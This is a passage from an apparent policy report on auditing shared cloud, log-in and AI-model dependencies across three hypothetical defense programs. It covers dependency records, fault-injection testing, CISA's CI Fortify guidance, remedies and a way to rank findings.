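Developers release new versions often, so staff might stop paying attention if every program had to report each one. An entry such as "always the newest version" can stay the same through these releases, but the agency would report any change of supplier, model, log-in service or update method, and any switch to a backup.

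### A minimum record for a defense program

DORA's almost 100 columns would be excessive for an audit of three programs, especially as so many firms made errors in the trial. The form below has ten fields. No government has adopted it, and the entries for Program B are hypothetical:

| Field | Hypothetical entry for Program B | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Program and contact | Intrusion detection at utilities; system manager | Agency records |
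| 2. Definition of failure | No usable results for 24 hours | Agency's decision |
| 3. Direct suppliers | Cloud Y; the reseller; X, through the central technology office | Contracts and invoices |
| 4. Suppliers' suppliers | M's developer; the reseller's cloud provider is unknown | Reseller's written reply |
| 5. Cloud region and log-in | One of Y's regions; log-in through X | B's settings |
| 6. AI model and version | M, always the newest version | Reseller's written reply and tests |
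| 7. Model's parent or training source | Unknown | M's developer has not answered |
| 8. Maintenance and updates | Firm P; security package G, with automatic updates | Contractor's answers |
| 9. Backups and time limits | Log-ins last eight hours; no emergency accounts; no substitute for M | Settings; agency's answer |
| 10. Last check and next report | Checked this month; reseller must report a new model within 14 days | Audit file; reseller's contract |

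Each company's entry would also include its own code and its parent company's code. The agency can fill in the first three fields from its own files, and for most of the others it will need to ask a supplier one or two questions. It should enter "unknown" where it has no answer and file the record instead of waiting for complete answers.

Fields 6 and 7 apply whether or not the program has a contract for the model. Program C's record would therefore name the open-weight model in field 6 and M as a training source in field 7. A search of the three records would find M, package G and X in all of them, and Firm P in A and B.

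The auditor should ask about the unknown in field 4 next. If the reseller also runs its product on cloud X, an outage there would stop B in a second way. B's staff could still log in with emergency accounts, but the program wouldn't work.

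## Confirming a shared dependency and choosing a remedy

In the hypothetical example, contracts, settings and letters from suppliers show that Programs A, B and C all depend on cloud X, but some of these records may be out of date. B's settings list X as its log-in authority, for example, but an old local account might still work. The most direct way to find out is fault injection, which means deliberately cutting B off from X for a limited time to see what stops. A disaster-recovery test is broader and includes the staff and their emergency plans.

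### From paper to a live test

The auditor starts with a document walk-through. She tells B's staff that X's identity service has been down since midnight and asks them to talk through their emergency plan. She asks what each step needs. If the plan tells staff to use an emergency account, she asks where they keep the password. It may be on a shared drive that they can open only by logging in through X. A walk-through takes an afternoon and can't interrupt anything, but it reveals only what the plan mentions or somebody in the room knows.

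In the next test, the auditor blocks the connection to X on a copy of B and tries to log in. The copy may be configured differently from the live program. Developers often give test systems simple local accounts, so the copy might work without X even if the live program would not. The auditor should compare the log-in settings of the two before she trusts the result.

The last step is to disconnect the live program from X at a planned time. B's agency blocks traffic to X at its own network, so X's other customers are not affected. Staff stay logged in for eight hours, so a two-hour test would show no failure unless some of them logged out first.

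Before the test, the team writes a stop rule listing the conditions for reconnecting immediately. For B, these might be a utility reporting a suspected intrusion, staff missing a harmless planted alarm for 30 minutes, or ten hours passing. One person needs the authority to stop the test and a way to reconnect B without logging in through X. The team should try the reconnection separately before the test.

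Blocking a connection simulates only a system that gives no answer. During the October 2025 outage, Amazon's support website could handle that kind of failure but not a system that gave invalid answers. The auditor should therefore also test slow and wrong replies, at least on the copy.

### What Google found by breaking its own systems

Google has run such tests for about 20 years. Its engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing program, or DiRT, in 2006 to cause failures deliberately and expose risks nobody had accounted for, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account first published in 2012, describes an annual company-wide exercise that lasts several days. The testers disable live systems and keep key experts and managers from helping.

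In one exercise, testers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by shutting down a data center. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the testers disconnected those because the simulated earthquake had hit headquarters too. The loss of the data center also made log-in systems fail in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but redirecting them required a system that the outage had affected.

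The exercise also exposed problems that would not appear on a software map. A system for approving internal requests switched to its backup, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change who the approvers were. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 did so in the next drill, but the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff who needed diesel fuel couldn't find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

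These tests occupy hundreds of staff, and DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes a loss of revenue. Google limits the damage by having experts from several teams review each test, requiring a plan to reverse it, and staffing a command center that can intervene. Google lets a service skip a test it would certainly fail, but not one its managers expect it to pass. An auditor could use the same rule. If B's staff already know that they would be locked out, disconnecting the live program would reveal little, and the agency can wait to run the test until it has installed a remedy.

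Google's experience is good evidence that removing a service can reveal dependencies its engineers didn't expect. It is weaker evidence that governments can do the same, because Google controls most of the systems it tests and can have the right people ready. The agency behind B can block its own connection to X, but it would need the reseller's help to remove model M.

### CI Fortify: planning to run while cut off

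On May 5, 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks infrastructure operators to prepare to work without outside connections during a conflict. It concerns *operational technology* (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and electrical switches. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators should assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and other outside services will be unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to the OT network.

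*Isolation*, one of the two objectives CISA sets, means disconnecting from outside and business networks while still delivering essential services. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) lists the steps. An operator identifies the customers it must keep serving, such as military bases, and sets a minimum level of service for them. It determines which equipment it needs to meet that level, then updates its plans so it can operate safely for weeks to months. It also arranges backup ways to receive government warnings.

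*Recovery* is the fallback if isolation fails. Operators should document their systems, back up important files, and practice replacing equipment or working manually. They should check whether recovery depends on something that would be unavailable, such as a vendor's licensing server.

The initiative follows advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), which set a more specific target of three months in isolation. CISA and the Australian agency then published joint instructions in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) warns that OT and office networks often share services, including log-in, domain names, backups and clocks. It recommends isolating systems in stages, with triggers for each stage set in advance. For example, a fictional electricity company first cuts off remote workers and later disconnects its control systems completely.

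The July instructions also warn that testing one vital system alone may not reveal all its dependencies. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, made a similar point about "short, isolated little tests" in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. But if a diversity audit disconnected A, B and C at once, it would cause the failure the government fears. A reasonable compromise is to disconnect all three copies together and the live programs one at a time. This would still miss some links, such as three emergency plans that rely on the same technician.

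CI Fortify is not binding, but Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to consider it after an incident. CISA has begun pilot assessments of operators. In October, its acting director said a program of tabletop exercises was nearly ready.

### Whether CI Fortify covers AI services

The general wording covers an AI model that runs on its developer's computers. Such a model is an outside service, so an operator who plans to lose every outside connection has to plan to lose the model. But the July instructions name cloud connections and never mention AI. The Australian agency's announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, mentions advanced AI only as something that makes attackers more capable.

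More direct advice came in December 2025, when CISA and several allied agencies issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025). Under these principles, operators should be able to turn AI features off and return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual work. They should also ask vendors where the models run and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. An operator who followed both documents would be fairly well prepared for an outage at a model's developer, but neither document addresses whether another operator relies on the same model.

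Both documents are for operators of physical infrastructure. In the hypothetical example, they would apply more clearly to the utilities that B protects than to B, and hardly at all to C. If utilities follow them and disconnect from outside networks in a crisis, B, which runs on cloud Y, may stop receiving their data just when an attack is most likely. The July instructions acknowledge that isolation reduces outside visibility. B's agency should therefore ask the utilities when they plan to disconnect and whether B could run on their premises.

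### Remedies for the hypothetical findings

The audit has produced three findings: all three programs need cloud X, A and B stop without model M, and C's model may have inherited M's blind spots. The fault tree gave four minimal cut sets, {X}, {M, c}, {a, b, c} and {a, Y, c}, where the small letters are each program's own faults. The table shows what each remedy would change:

| Hypothetical finding | Remedy | Effect on the cut sets | New dependency |
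|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud X | Separate log-in for B | Removes {X}; X now stops all three only if B also fails | The new log-in supplier |
| Cloud X | Standby for C on another cloud | Removes {X}; X now stops all three only if C or its standby also fails | The other cloud, and the system that copies data and switches |
| Model M | Local model held ready for B | Removes {M, c}; a third failure is now necessary | Computers to run it, and someone to update it |
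| Model M | Manual procedure for A | Removes {M, c}; a third failure is now necessary | Trained staff |
| Inherited blind spots | Fixed rules or human checks in C | None on this tree, which covers only outages | People who write the rules or do the checks |
| Any | Accept the risk | None | None |

**Cloud X.** A separate log-in is probably the cheapest way to remove {X}, since B's computers already run elsewhere. The agency has to check where the new log-in supplier rents its servers, because if it rents them from X, {X} remains. Google's engineers made a similar mistake when they moved services to workstations inside the same earthquake zone. Emergency accounts cost even less, but they add passwords that an intruder could steal.

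A standby for C protects the data and computing as well as the log-in, but is more complicated. Switching to a backup can also create a new shared dependency, as it did in Microsoft's November 2026 outage. If C moves to cloud Y in an emergency, its staff might end up logging in to Y through X, as B's staff do now.

If the government considers losing any two programs an emergency, it would need both remedies. With only a separate log-in for B, an outage at X still stops A and C, and with only a standby for C, it still stops A and B.

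If an agency chose the open-weight model that C uses as a local substitute for Model M because the government already knows it, a fault in that model could stop both C and the substitute. An outage at M would then leave the government with nothing again. An older version of M would not help either if it runs on the same developer's computers.

A manual procedure avoids AI, but it needs enough people. If A handles 600 laboratory reports a day and one scientist can read 60, the agency needs ten trained scientists, and it may have bought the AI model because it didn't have them. The July instructions for CI Fortify warn that operators will compete in a crisis for the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. If A and B both plan to call Firm P when M fails, their remedies share a dependency.

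**Inherited blind spots.** Matched probes, test cases that give each program the same difficulty, are the better test of this finding. Disconnection can't confirm it, because C runs without M. If the developer of C's model kept a version from before training it on M's answers, the auditor could run the probes on both versions. New mistakes in the later version that match M's would be evidence that C inherited them.

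Buying a different model for C might not help much, since models from different developers also share mistakes. A fixed rule that looks for later corrections would catch one known type of error, but it needs maintenance and does nothing about undiscovered blind spots. A person could also check the most important messages.

Accepting a risk is also legitimate. The agencies might accept {a, b, c}, since it requires three separate faults. Someone should sign the decision and set a date to review it, so that officials can later tell that the risk was accepted and not forgotten.

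The government can reduce the risk of joint failure without changing every program. Suppose B alone gets a separate log-in that fails as rarely as X, and a local model that works nine times out of ten. With the invented probabilities used for the fault tree, the chance of losing all three programs in a week falls from 0.0015 to 0.00017, or by about 89%. But if the programs also share an unknown cause of failure, as in the earlier example with a β of 5%, the same changes cut the total chance by only a little over a third.

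### Is diversity worth the cost?

Computer security experts have argued about software monocultures for more than 20 years. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors warned that Microsoft's dominance had created one. Because most computers ran the same operating system, an attacker who found one flaw could use it against nearly all of them. Geer and his co-authors wanted governments to treat this as a security problem and encourage alternatives.

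Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the danger of a monoculture had to be weighed against other risks. Many attacks exploit bad settings instead of flaws in the software, and staff who run only one system can learn to configure it well. For software flaws, they favored automated diversity, in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently. An attack that works on one copy is then likely to fail on the next. A monoculture with this protection could be a sensible choice.

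Their first point applies well to log-ins. A second log-in service gives B's agency a second set of accounts to manage and another chance to leave an old account open. A small agency with two administrators might be safer with one service and a few closely guarded emergency accounts.

The case for automated diversity is much weaker for AI models. Rearranging a program's memory changes how an attack works but not the program's answers, and the trouble with M is that its answers may be wrong. Giving every customer a rearranged copy of M would leave its blind spots in place, and would not help if M's developer had an outage or the government ordered agencies to stop using M. Geer's concern therefore seems more persuasive for a hosted model than for an ordinary program that each agency runs itself.

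How easily an agency can switch to a second model depends partly on how it built its software. The Secret Service, for example, replaced Claude far more easily than the Pentagon did. The second model may also perform worse. In the 2026 comparison by Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models chose the wrong one of two answers about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for leading models. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so such a weak model would be a poor substitute on similar work.

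Holding a weaker model in reserve lowers quality much less than using it every day. If B had those error rates and used the small model only when M was down, say 1% of the time, its average error rate would rise from 11% to about 11.2%. B's staff would still need to know when the switch happened, because the error rate would triple during the outage.

A second cloud has a similar range of costs. An agency can store a copy of its data elsewhere fairly cheaply, but restarting a program from that copy takes days if nobody has practiced. Keeping a second set of computers running makes switching faster but may nearly double the computing bill. An agency should work out how long it can wait for a program to restart before choosing how much backup capacity to buy.

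### Setting priorities without precise probabilities

An auditor can rank findings by asking four questions, none of which needs a probability:

1. How many defense programs would fail together?
2. How long would it take to restore them, compared with how long the government can wait?
3. Is there a substitute that someone has tested?
4. How good is the evidence?

The ranking of findings depends first on how many programs they affect. Among findings that affect the same number, those with longer restoration times rank higher, as do those without a tested substitute. Confidence does not affect the ranking, because moving low-confidence findings down the list would always make the dependencies that agencies had investigated least look least urgent. Confidence instead determines the next step. Good evidence justifies paying for a remedy, and poor evidence justifies paying for a test.

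Applied to the hypothetical findings, the rule gives these results:

| Hypothetical finding | Programs affected | Time to restore | Tested substitute | Confidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud X | Three | Hours to months | None | High: settings and a disconnection test | Separate log-in for B |
| Inherited blind spots | Possibly three | Unknown; staff may not notice the errors | None | Low: seven joint errors on the probes, about four expected | More probes |
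| Model M | Two, or three if C has its own fault | Hours to weeks | None | High: usage log, and the reseller's reply | Local model for B |

The restoration times reflect the range of recent cases. In the example, 24 hours without results counts as failure. Microsoft's outage came close to that limit, while the suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted weeks and the disruption of Amazon's Gulf regions lasted months.

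The blind spots are hard to rank because nobody knows whether their restoration time is longer than X's, which would put them first. The government doesn't have to wait for the answer, since it can buy B a new log-in while the auditor runs more probes. The next money for a remedy would go to M, unless the probes showed that C had inherited M's mistakes.

In MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, similarly advises single organizations to start by identifying their most important systems and the minimum level at which these must keep working, and to separate them from things whose loss would be "just an inconvenience". The same distinction is useful for shared dependencies, since counting programs treats them all as equally important. An official who thinks losing B would be far worse than losing A and C together should say so before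 the auditor ranks anything.

The rule can also rank a dependency too low when it fails often. If X almost never failed and M failed every month, M might deserve the first remedy even though it affects fewer programs. The auditor can notice a difference that large without precise figures, and she should record her reason for changing the order.
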